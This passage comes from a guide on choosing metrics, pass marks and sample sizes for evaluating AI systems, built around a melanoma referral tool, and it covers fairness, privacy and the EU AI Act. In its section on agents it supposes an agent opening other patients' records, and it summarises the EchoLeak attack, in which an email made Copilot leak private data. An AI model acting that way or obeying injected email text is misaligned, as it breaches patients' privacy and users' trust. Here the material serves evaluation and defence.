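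They recommend a metric called *net benefit*, which subtracts a weighted count of false alarms from the number of cancers found. With U at 99, the current tool's 1,980 false alarms cancel out 20 of its 95 detections, so it is worth as much as a tool that finds 75 melanomas with no false alarms. The equivalent figure for the stricter version is 59. Net benefit and expected cost always rank a given set of decisions the same way, but many people will find 75 melanomas easier to picture than a cost of 0.25.

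Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. It should also either measure only statistical performance or account correctly for the consequences of errors. The ovarian model shows why the first criterion matters. In a test on 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, all the strictly proper measures improved. Accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, because the correction moved more women with harmless tumours above that threshold, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have rejected the correction.

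For the skin tool, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that AUROC can be deceptive when a disease is very rare, but Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, since it measures only how well a model separates the two groups. They also note that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though almost nobody would then reach the threshold. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing models before anyone has set a threshold, but the practices cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

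### What a combined score hides

Some metrics merge others into one number, and the weights can be hard to see. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It solves the problem of the program that always answers "do not refer", which scores only 50%, against 87.5% for the current tool. But it also sets U without anyone choosing the value. When 1% of patients have melanoma, each patient with melanoma counts as much as 99 patients without it, so U is 99. In the hospital clinic, where 20% have melanoma, U drops to 4, even though missing a melanoma is no less harmful there.

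The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. The current tool scores 0.09 and the stricter version 0.46, although the stricter version misses eight times as many cancers. A more general form, the F-beta score, has a setting called beta that gives recall more weight:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

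The current tool scores higher only when beta exceeds about 5.6, and nobody could guess that figure from their views on missed cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also argue that beta's non-linear effect makes it hard for developers to express a priority through it and for outsiders to work out afterwards what that priority was.

F1 was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of Van Calster and colleagues' criteria. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* also advises against F-beta. F-beta can still be appropriate for tasks such as finding every lesion in a scan, where true negatives can't be meaningfully counted.

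A weighted sum is easier to read than an F-score, but it gets complicated as the number of metrics grows. Reporting each metric separately is the most transparent option, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that the team still makes a value judgement when it decides what level each metric must reach. For the skin tool, it seems best to publish the four counts from the outcome table, so that anyone can calculate the other metrics, and to compare versions by expected cost or net benefit.

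### The Metrics Reloaded procedure

People often choose metrics out of habit. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, report that the organizers of a quarter of competitions in their field between 2018 and 2022 justified their metrics by saying that others commonly used them, and more than half gave no justification. Three competitions based their final rankings on two metrics that were the same metric under different names.

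*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives a more deliberate procedure for choosing metrics for medical and biological image analysis. A team using it describes its problem in a "fingerprint", a set of answers to fixed questions. The team first identifies the type of task, such as classifying a whole image or outlining a tumour. It then records whether some errors are worse than others, whether anyone can quantify how bad each error is, and whether the disease is as common in the test data as where the system will be used.

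The answers lead through a flowchart to a set of metrics. For a tool that classifies whole images, there are up to four choices to make, and the skin tool's answers would lead to roughly these:

1. *A metric for all classes together.* Expected cost is the default when some errors are worse than others.
2. *A metric for one class, here melanoma.* Net benefit and expected cost suit a threshold based on costs and benefits. If the team instead fixes recall at 95%, it should report the specificity that the tool achieves at that recall.
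3. *A metric that covers many thresholds.* AUROC is the default.
4. *A metric for the probabilities, if doctors will see them.* One option is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for melanoma, 0 for none).

The team should choose the decision threshold on separate data and use that threshold for every metric that needs one. It should also account for patients with several photographs, because 30 pictures of the same mark on one patient are not 30 independent tests.

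More than 70 experts developed the procedure through workshops and surveys, and at least three quarters of them agreed on each part of the flowchart. A companion study, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, collected 37 sources of error in choosing and using metrics. The experts concede that no method exists to show that one set of metrics is better than another, so the procedure is based on their agreement. A team that follows it can expect to avoid known mistakes but has no proof that its tool will be better.

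Reinke and colleagues describe an online version with shortcuts for 21 common uses, and they are extending the procedure to surgery and to image reconstruction and synthesis. The procedure mainly covers how well a system's output matches a reference, such as an expert's label, so teams need other sources for most of the remaining aspects.

### Fairness

The COMPAS dispute showed that a system can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. A formula that Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why:

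FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of healthy patients whom the tool refers. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of melanomas that it misses, so recall is 1 − FNR. The formula follows from counting patients. Multiplying p by recall gives the melanomas found, as a share of all patients. Multiplying the result by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the number of false alarms for each melanoma found, gives the false alarms as a share of all patients. If PPV is 5%, for example, there are 19 false alarms for each melanoma found. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of patients who are healthy, then gives the FPR.

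Suppose 1% of patients with light skin and 0.2% of patients with dark skin have melanoma, and the team wants 95% recall and 5% PPV in both groups.

| Per 10,000 patients | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 100 | 20 |
| Melanomas found | 95 | 19 |
| False alarms | 1,805 | 361 |
| False-positive rate | 18.2% | 3.6% |

A healthy patient with light skin is five times as likely to get a needless referral as one with dark skin. The team cannot remove this difference without making another measure unequal. If it raises the false-positive rate for dark skin to 18.2%, referred patients with dark skin will be much less likely to have melanoma than those with light skin, as in the earlier example. If it lowers the rate for light skin to 3.6% and keeps PPV at 5%, the tool can find only 19 of the 100 melanomas on light skin. This conflict would disappear only if melanoma were equally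 common in both groups or the tool made no errors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar conflict using different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the false-positive rates were 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 made both error rates almost equal, but a person with a score of 0.40 would then count as high-risk in the second group and low-risk in the first.

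The book suggests choosing a metric by the consequences of each error. Equal false-negative rates may matter most in screening, where a positive result leads only to a second look. Equal false-positive rates matter more for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended. For a score that doctors interpret themselves, a given value should mean the same risk in every group. The skin tool is closest to screening, so the difference in recall between skin tones is a sensible main metric. It is better than the accuracy gap Cresswell describes, because missing all 20 melanomas on dark skin would lower accuracy for that group by only 0.2 percentage points.

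A gap can also shrink without the tool improving. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's false-positive rate depends on how risk is spread within the group, which makes it a poor guide to how well the group is doing. If another 9,900 people with light skin and obviously harmless marks came in, and the tool referred none of them, the rate for light skin would halve to 9.1%, but the same 1,805 people would still have been referred needlessly. The developers could also close the recall gap by making the tool worse on light skin. The team should therefore publish the figures for each group as well as the gap.

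### Privacy

A membership-inference test measures whether an attacker can tell whose records were used to train the tool. The team could take 1,000 patients whose photographs were in the training data and 1,000 similar patients whose photographs were not, then run an attack that tries to tell them apart. A useful metric is the share of training patients the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of the other patients.

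Suppose the attack picks out 60 of the training patients and 10 of the others. It classifies 52.5% of the 2,000 people correctly, which looks little better than chance. But six out of every seven people it picks out were in the training data, so the privacy risk to those it picks out is high.

The test covers only the attacks that the team tried, whereas differential privacy also covers stronger ones. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

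Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The metric is the pair of numbers ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Together they limit how well any attack can tell training patients from outsiders. If ε is 1 and δ is close to 0, an attacker who wrongly picks out 1% of outsiders can correctly pick out at most about 2.7% of training patients. If ε is 8, the formula gives a limit of nearly 3,000%, which rules nothing out because no attacker can pick out more than 100%. The attack in the example picked out training patients at six times the rate of outsiders, so, leaving aside sampling error, ε must be at least 1.8.

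Differential privacy is the better choice if the developers plan to release the model publicly, since attackers could then work on it for years. A practice that buys a finished tool may have to test it with attacks instead, because ε describes the training procedure and can't be determined from the model alone. Differential privacy usually protects one record at a time, so a patient with five photographs gets weaker protection unless the developers count all five as one record. It also doesn't stop anyone from stealing the photographs from a server.

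### Robustness

Cresswell describes a test in which an attacker searches for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error. To turn this into a metric for the skin tool, the team could attack each melanoma photograph this way, limiting how much any pixel may change, and count how many melanomas the tool still refers. A weak attack will make the tool look more robust than it is.

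The limit on pixel changes also excludes most of the problems with photographs taken in a family doctor's surgery, such as blur and poor lighting. Few people have a reason to trick the doctor's tool into missing a cancer, so recall on photographs with these ordinary faults would be a better main metric. The attack would matter more if, for example, an insurer used the tool to approve payments, because claimants would gain from fooling it.

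The team should look at the remaining recall as well as the drop. A tool whose recall falls from 95% to 88% on blurred photographs loses more than one whose recall falls from 80% to 79%, but it still finds more cancers. Protection against attacks can damage privacy. Cresswell cites a study of six common defences, all of which made membership-inference attacks more successful.

### Explainability

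*Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known method, explains a result by building a much simpler model that approximates the original for inputs close to the one in question. To measure fidelity, the team could make several hundred copies of a photograph with different patches hidden, run both models on every copy, and average the squared difference between their scores. It should compare scores instead of final results because, if the tool outputs "refer" for every copy, a simple model that always outputs "refer" will agree perfectly without explaining anything.

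Some explanations are only heat maps, which contain no predictions to compare. The team can test a heat map by hiding the highlighted area and measuring how often the result changes, then do the same with a random area of the same size. If the result changes about as often both times, the map does not show what affects the result.

Average fidelity can hide differences between groups. Cresswell cites research which found that explanations of neural networks often match the model better for some groups than for others, so the team should calculate fidelity for each skin tone. A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. If the aim is for doctors to catch the tool's mistakes, the team should compare how many they catch with and without the explanation.

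### Uncertainty

For conformal prediction, the natural metric is *coverage*, the share of cases in which the set of possible answers contains the right one. The developers score how badly the right answer fits the model's output on separate photographs. To aim for 95% coverage, they choose a cut-off that about 95% of those scores fall below. For a new photograph, the set includes every answer whose score is below the cut-off. The skin tool might return "melanoma", "harmless" or both. The developers should also report the average set size, because a tool that always returned both answers would have perfect coverage.

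The guarantee holds only if new photographs resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, so it may not hold for a new camera. It is also an average over all patients, and since only 1% have melanoma, the tool could reach 95% coverage while leaving out the right answer for every patient with melanoma. The team should therefore measure coverage separately for patients with melanoma and for each skin tone. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group, but Cresswell warns that this tends to produce larger sets and leaves fewer photographs for setting each cut-off.

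If doctors see a probability instead of a set, the team needs to check *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. For example, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should have melanoma. A common metric, expected calibration error, sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot with confidence intervals, because the single number depends on the grouping and does not show whether the model overstates or understates risk. Calibration is not enough by itself either. A tool that gave every patient a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated for the 10,000 patients, but it would not help doctors tell which of them have melanoma.

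### Agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or email. Agents are now usually built on a language model. The practices might use one to write referral letters. It would look up the patient's history, draft a letter, and send it once the doctor approved it.

The team needs to check more than the finished letter, because the agent could do harm while producing it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome. One of its process metrics is the *constraint-violation rate*, which the team could define as the share of runs in which the agent breaks at least one rule. If the agent wrote a good letter in 970 of 1,000 test runs but opened another patient's record in 40, its success rate would be 97% and its violation rate 4%.

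The team has to choose whether to report violations per step or per run. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a violation, and the steps are independent, about 9.5% of 20-step runs will contain at least one. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure. The rate per run is more useful for the practices, since each run concerns a real patient.

A violation rate covers only written rules and logged actions. It also counts opening one wrong record the same as emailing every photograph to a stranger, so the team should count the most serious violations separately. An agent that did nothing would break no rules, so the team has to report the success rate alongside the violation rate.

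If the agent reads messages from outsiders, the team should also measure how often deliberate attacks succeed. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Ordinary test runs contain no such emails, so an agent could have a violation rate of zero in them and still be open to this attack.

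## Setting pass marks and sample sizes

The skin-lesion tool found 95 of 100 melanomas but narrowly fails the pass mark suggested earlier, which requires the test to show with 95% confidence that the tool refers at least nine in ten patients with melanoma. A tool that caught only 90% of melanomas would miss five or fewer out of 100 about 5.8% of the time, and 95% confidence allows only 5%. A team setting a pass mark therefore has to choose both a level and the strength of the evidence for it, and the evidence is often the more expensive part.

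### Where the level comes from

A team can base the pass mark on the performance of the procedure the tool will replace or support, on the most harm people will tolerate, or on a figure in a law or standard.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare the tool with existing care by imagining a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, and everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner (GP) notices a suspicious mark. The tool should perform better than the dermatologists if it replaces the yearly check, but a lower level may be enough if it only assists the GPs. This leaves open whether the tool has to match the average dermatologist or the best one. The researchers add that some people might ask for more than human performance, because AI systems can be biased and patients may find their decisions hard to contest.

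The lower pass mark for an assisting tool is safe only if doctors keep examining patients for themselves. Suppose that GPs alone refer 80% of melanomas and the tool alone flags 70%. If GPs refer whenever they suspect melanoma or the tool flags it, and their misses are unrelated, only 20% × 30% = 6% of melanomas are missed. If busy GPs simply follow the tool, 30% are missed, which is worse than having no tool. The true figure will probably lie in between, partly because GPs and the tool are likely to miss the same faint melanomas. It is better to set the pass mark for doctor and tool together, and to compare their results with those of doctors working alone on similar patients.

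A limit on harm starts from how much harm people can accept. If the practices will tolerate at most 5 missed melanomas among their 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, they need a recall of at least 95%. If the dermatologists can see 2,000 referred patients, and 95 of them have melanoma, the tool may raise at most 1,905 false alarms. That requires a specificity of at least 80.8%, and the current tool's is 80%. The practices would have to find 75 more appointments, improve the tool or accept more missed cancers.

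A harm limit can also lead a team to reject an improvement. If GPs alone find 80% of melanomas and GPs with the tool find 92%, a strict limit of 95% would rule out the tool and leave GPs finding 80%. The team should know how well current care performs, even if it bases its pass mark on something else.

### How many melanomas the test needs

Suppose the team settles on a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, and allows no misses in the test. It can work out the number of melanomas it needs as follows:

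1. Take the borderline case, a tool whose true recall is exactly 95%.
2. That tool catches any one melanoma with probability 0.95, so it catches all of n unrelated melanomas with probability 0.95^n.
3. Find the smallest n for which this probability is 5% or less. With 58 melanomas it is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%.

The test therefore needs 59 melanomas, or about 5,900 patients at a prevalence of 1%. The number of melanomas varies by chance, so a team that wants to be 95% sure of getting 59 should plan for about 7,300 patients. As a rule of thumb, if the tool catches all n melanomas in a test, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of melanomas in general.

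The 95% confidence level means that the test will pass a tool with a recall below 95% at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how good such tools usually are.

This small test is hard on good tools. One with a true recall of 97% passes with probability 0.97^59, or about 17%. Even a tool that catches 99% of melanomas fails almost half the time. The remedy is to test on more melanomas and allow some misses. If R is the true recall and the test allows c misses among n melanomas, the chance of passing is:

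P(pass) = sum over k from 0 to c of C(n, k) × (1 − R)^k × R^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k melanomas the tool misses. Each row below gives a test that, if passed, shows with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%.

| Melanomas | Misses allowed | Patients at 1% prevalence | Chance of passing if true recall is 97% | Chance of passing if true recall is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
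| 59 | 0 | 5,900 | 17% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 18,100 | 37% | 96% |
| 336 | 10 | 33,600 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 601 | 21 | 60,100 | 80% | Over 99% |

A test ten times as large raises the 97% tool's chance of passing from 17% to 80%. If the developers have reason to think their tool catches 99% of melanomas, a test with 181 melanomas is plenty. They should therefore estimate the tool's recall on separate data before choosing the size of the final test. If they expect 97% and can find only 181 melanomas, they know the tool will probably fail, and can look for more data or discuss a different pass mark before anyone has seen a result.

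Few teams can photograph 60,100 patients. Recall concerns only patients with melanoma, so a team can take melanomas from hospital archives instead, although these hold only the cancers that somebody recognised. Measuring specificity needs far fewer patients. The 5,900 patients in the smallest test include about 5,840 without melanoma, enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within about one percentage point.

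According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the most common way to estimate this kind of uncertainty in machine learning is bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets at random from the original one and uses the spread of their scores to show how uncertain the original score is. Bootstrapping works poorly when misses are rare. If the tool missed none of 59 melanomas, it also misses none in any test set drawn from them, so the bootstrap gives an interval from 100% to 100%, a problem the formula above avoids.

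### Small groups of patients

The tool can pass on all patients combined but fail for one group. If only 20 of the 601 melanomas were on dark skin, the tool could miss all 20 and still pass.

Small groups give imprecise estimates, as the archive figures used earlier show. The tool referred 48 of 60 melanomas on dark skin, or 80%. With 95% confidence, its true recall for that group is at least about 70%. The gap in recall between light and dark skin was 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 24 points. The team can be fairly sure that there is a gap, but can't tell whether it is minor or very large.

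Setting a separate pass mark for each group solves the problem of hidden failures, but it can require a very large sample. If 0.2% of patients with dark skin have melanoma, the team needs about 29,500 of them to find 59 cases. With only 20 cases and no misses, the team can show a recall of 86%, not 95%.

Requiring a tool to pass in every group makes good tools more likely to fail. If a good tool has an 80% chance of passing in each group, and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing in two groups and only a 26% chance in six. This is one form of the wider problem of false alarms when many tests run at once. The requirement does not make it easier for a bad tool to pass, because a tool that falls short for dark skin still has to pass the dark-skin test, which it does at most 5% of the time.

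Groups also overlap. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps each group's share the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that balancing several properties at once takes a very large dataset, and that balancing each one separately may give poor estimates for combinations such as black women. Photographs from different devices can need balancing too.

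When a team cannot find enough cases, it could pool data with other hospitals. It could also report the weaker level the evidence supports and ask doctors and patients from the group whether 86% is enough. Withholding the tool from that group could be riskier than using it, because the patients would then depend on doctors who may miss more melanomas on their own. Merging the group into a larger one after seeing the results would only hide the problem.

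### Repeated runs and related test items

The calculations so far assume that each melanoma is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that 60 photographs come from 20 patients, with three photographs of each melanoma. If the tool always gets all three right or all three wrong, the test contains only 20 independent results. A perfect score then shows a recall of at least 86%, but a team that counted photographs would report at least 95%. Developers can partly avoid this problem by dividing their data by patient instead of by photograph. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues prefer this when the aim is to predict performance on new patients, but note that it makes it harder to balance properties that differ between photographs.

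Systems built on language models have a similar problem, because the same input can produce different outputs. The practices' letter-writing agent might write a good letter from a patient's record on Monday and a bad one from the same record on Tuesday. Running it several times on each record shows how consistent it is, but ten runs on one record are still evidence about only one patient.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report that NIST numbers AI 800-3, separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the particular questions in the test. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of a similar kind. For n questions with m runs each, the variance (the squared standard error) of the average score is roughly:

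- W / (n × m) for benchmark accuracy
- B / n + W / (n × m) for generalised accuracy

W measures how much results vary between runs of the same question, and B measures how much the system's true success rate varies between questions. Suppose the letter agent succeeds 90% of the time, and that half of the variation comes from each source, so B and W are both 0.045. The 95% margins of error are then:

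| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients, 1 run each | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 100 patients, 10 runs each | ±1.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 patients, 1 run each | ±1.3 points | ±1.9 points |

The second and third tests both use 1,000 runs, but the third gives a far more precise estimate of accuracy on future patients. Extra runs on the same 100 patients could never bring the margin for generalised accuracy below 4.2 points. Generalised accuracy is usually what matters when deciding whether to release a system, and the 59-melanoma calculation is also about this kind of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether a new version does better than the old one on a fixed set of cases.

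Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, which answered questions from three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer could conclude that one model is better overall when it only did better on the benchmark questions.

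The report recommends considering a *generalised linear mixed model*, an established statistical method that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

Here p is the chance that the system answers a given question correctly, a reflects the system's overall ability, and u reflects how easy the question is. The method assumes that the values of u follow a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. On the NIST data, it gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The gain depends on the extra assumptions being right, which evaluators can partly check. A team testing one tool may gain less, because it has less data on how hard each question is than researchers comparing 22 models.

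The models also show patterns that an average does not. A set of the language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get the same table problem right every time or wrong every time, but were less consistent from one run to the next on the logic problems. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty ratings in one benchmark were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. A team that fills a test with photographs that doctors find hard may therefore miss the ones that are hard for the tool.

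Other researchers use mixed models to account for different groupings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a term for each prompt to account for repeated answers to the same prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a term for each scientific paper because it assessed several review comments on the same paper. A simpler analysis, which averaged the results for each paper, gave borderline evidence that GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer differed in factual correctness (p = 0.046), while the mixed model gave much stronger evidence (p < 0.001). A team should choose its method of analysis when it sets its pass mark, since a later choice could decide whether the system passes.

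Repeated runs matter most when the pass mark concerns reliability over many uses. An agent that succeeds in 98% of runs has a 90% chance of looking perfect in five test runs, but only a 30% chance of getting through 60 without a failure. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested how well five runs per task predict measures of success over 60. Simple estimates were wrong by about 13 to 15 percentage points on average. A method that first estimated how success rates are spread across all the tasks cut the error to between 1.4 and 6.6 points. On two of the three datasets, the simple estimates did better at predicting success over no more runs than had been observed, so the more complicated method is mainly useful for predicting success over more runs than that.

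### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets out a procedure for testing high-risk systems but does not give a numerical pass mark. Article 9(8), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the makers of these systems, whom the Act calls providers, to test them before putting them on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers must also keep the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, at a level judged acceptable. They have to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another, which is similar to Cresswell's concern about interactions.

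The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". It could mean a pass mark with a stated confidence level, such as recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. It could also mean the predicted probability at which the tool recommends referral, such as 1%. A careful provider would record both before testing.

Two other parts of the Act turn these choices into paperwork. Besides the "appropriate" level of accuracy, Article 15, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers have to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, where a practice buying the tool can read them. The technical documentation, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out, has to contain:

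- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the overall expected accuracy, and the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements

The annex explicitly requires providers to justify their metrics, but not their thresholds. However, providers must also describe their risk management in detail, and a sensible description would explain why the thresholds are high enough.

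### When the duties apply, and the missing standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain systems in education and law enforcement. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to the skin tool.

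Two exceptions could reduce what the tool's maker has to do. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full in those areas. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start selling the skin tool in July 2028 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 9(8), unless the tool was intended for public authorities.

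If providers follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support a law, authorities will presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. The standards bodies planned a single standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, announced an exceptional measure to speed up their AI work. But by July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed part 2 as a standard on transparency and showed no part on accuracy or robustness. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of a new part 4 on accuracy. DIN lists the same start date for a part 5 on robustness. Anyone ordering a draft should check its contents, because DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry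 for part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title but describes a standard on transparency.

The new standard is unlikely to set a pass mark for melanoma. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". A separate draft on evaluating computer vision systems may be more useful for the skin tool. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier version of the accuracy standard to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, and to leave the value judgements to providers. They doubt that standards for particular tasks will settle those judgements either.

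### What providers still decide

The provider chooses the metric, the pass mark, the confidence level, the groups and the number of test cases. It also strongly influences what counts as appropriate, because the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends. A company that describes its skin tool as an aid for GPs can argue for a lower pass mark than one that offers a replacement for dermatologists. The definition covers sales materials as well as technical documents, so advertising the tool as "as good as a dermatologist" would weaken that argument.

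Article 9(8) does not set a minimum sample size. A company could choose a pass mark of at least 80% recall with 90% confidence, and could meet it by testing the tool on 11 melanomas with no misses. For a medical device like the skin tool, an outside assessment body would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

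## Fixing the plan before development, and changing it later

The EU AI Act requires providers to define their metrics before they test a system. Cresswell wants practitioners to choose them even earlier, before development, because this will clarify the goals and because nobody can measure progress without a metric. Another reason to choose early, which Cresswell does not give, is that a team that waits until it has results can pick whichever measure makes its system look best.

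### Finding disagreements early

Suppose the practices ask everyone involved how many false alarms they would accept for each melanoma that the skin tool finds. The dermatologist writes 10 and a patient writes 50, although both had agreed that the tool should "send few patients with harmless marks to a specialist". The current tool raises about 21 false alarms per melanoma found, so the dermatologist would reject it and the patient would accept it. If they discover this disagreement before development, they can agree on a figure for the developers to aim at. If they settle on 21 only afterwards, the dermatologist may suspect that the developers proposed that figure because the tool had already reached it.

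The COMPAS dispute shows that late discovery of a conflict between definitions of fairness can do harm. Journalists and the company behind the tool began arguing publicly over the two definitions only in 2016, when courts were already using its scores. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) say in *Fairness Hacking* that they cannot claim either side deliberately picked a definition to suit its case. Choosing a definition earlier could not have removed the conflict, but judges and defendants could have argued about it before the scores affected anyone.

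There is little direct evidence that choosing early clarifies goals. Researchers in several fields *preregister* their studies, meaning they record a dated plan before collecting or analysing data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) mentions that many of them find this makes their work more deliberate, but calls these reports anecdotal.

### How luck flatters the best of many versions

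Suppose the developers train 27 versions of the skin tool, and each would find exactly 90% of melanomas in the long run. They test each version on a different set of 100 melanomas. The standard error, which is roughly how far chance moves a single score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true level. The developers can therefore expect the top-scoring version to score about 96%, although it is no better than the others.

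The table shows how this effect grows. The last column uses the pass mark of at least 90% recall with 95% confidence, which allows four misses in 100.

| Versions tested | Average luck in the best score, in standard errors | Chance that at least one version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 48% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 70% |

If a team tests every version on the same 100 melanomas, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so the effect is smaller. A similar effect occurs when a team tries many metrics on one version and reports the best.

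The developers can fix this by using the first results to choose a version, then testing only that version on new melanomas. On average, its score will fall back to 90%.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. The conference version adds that one provider tested 27 versions before making public one that ranked second.

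Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how much luck had helped. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

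The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. The operators object that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than statistical noise. They add that any provider may test privately, and that helping providers find their best model is good.

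The operators are right that a 17-point difference is ordinary noise when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. But a provider benefits from that noise if it can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, so some of the simulated gain would be real, and the operators' smaller figure seems a better guide to the effect of luck alone.

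Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena planned instead that if more than 10 versions had been in private testing at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. These votes work like the second test on new melanomas. A medical tool's score gets no such automatic correction, so its maker could keep advertising a lucky 96% for years.

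### Fairness hacking

Trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result is called *p-hacking*. Meding and Hagendorff describe a version of it for fairness tests, where the evaluator may want to find a gap or hide one. They trained a model on US survey data to predict how much healthcare people would use, then used 12 fairness metrics to compare its results for Black and white people. Eight metrics indicated bias against Black people and four against white people. A company could report only one of those four without making a false statement.

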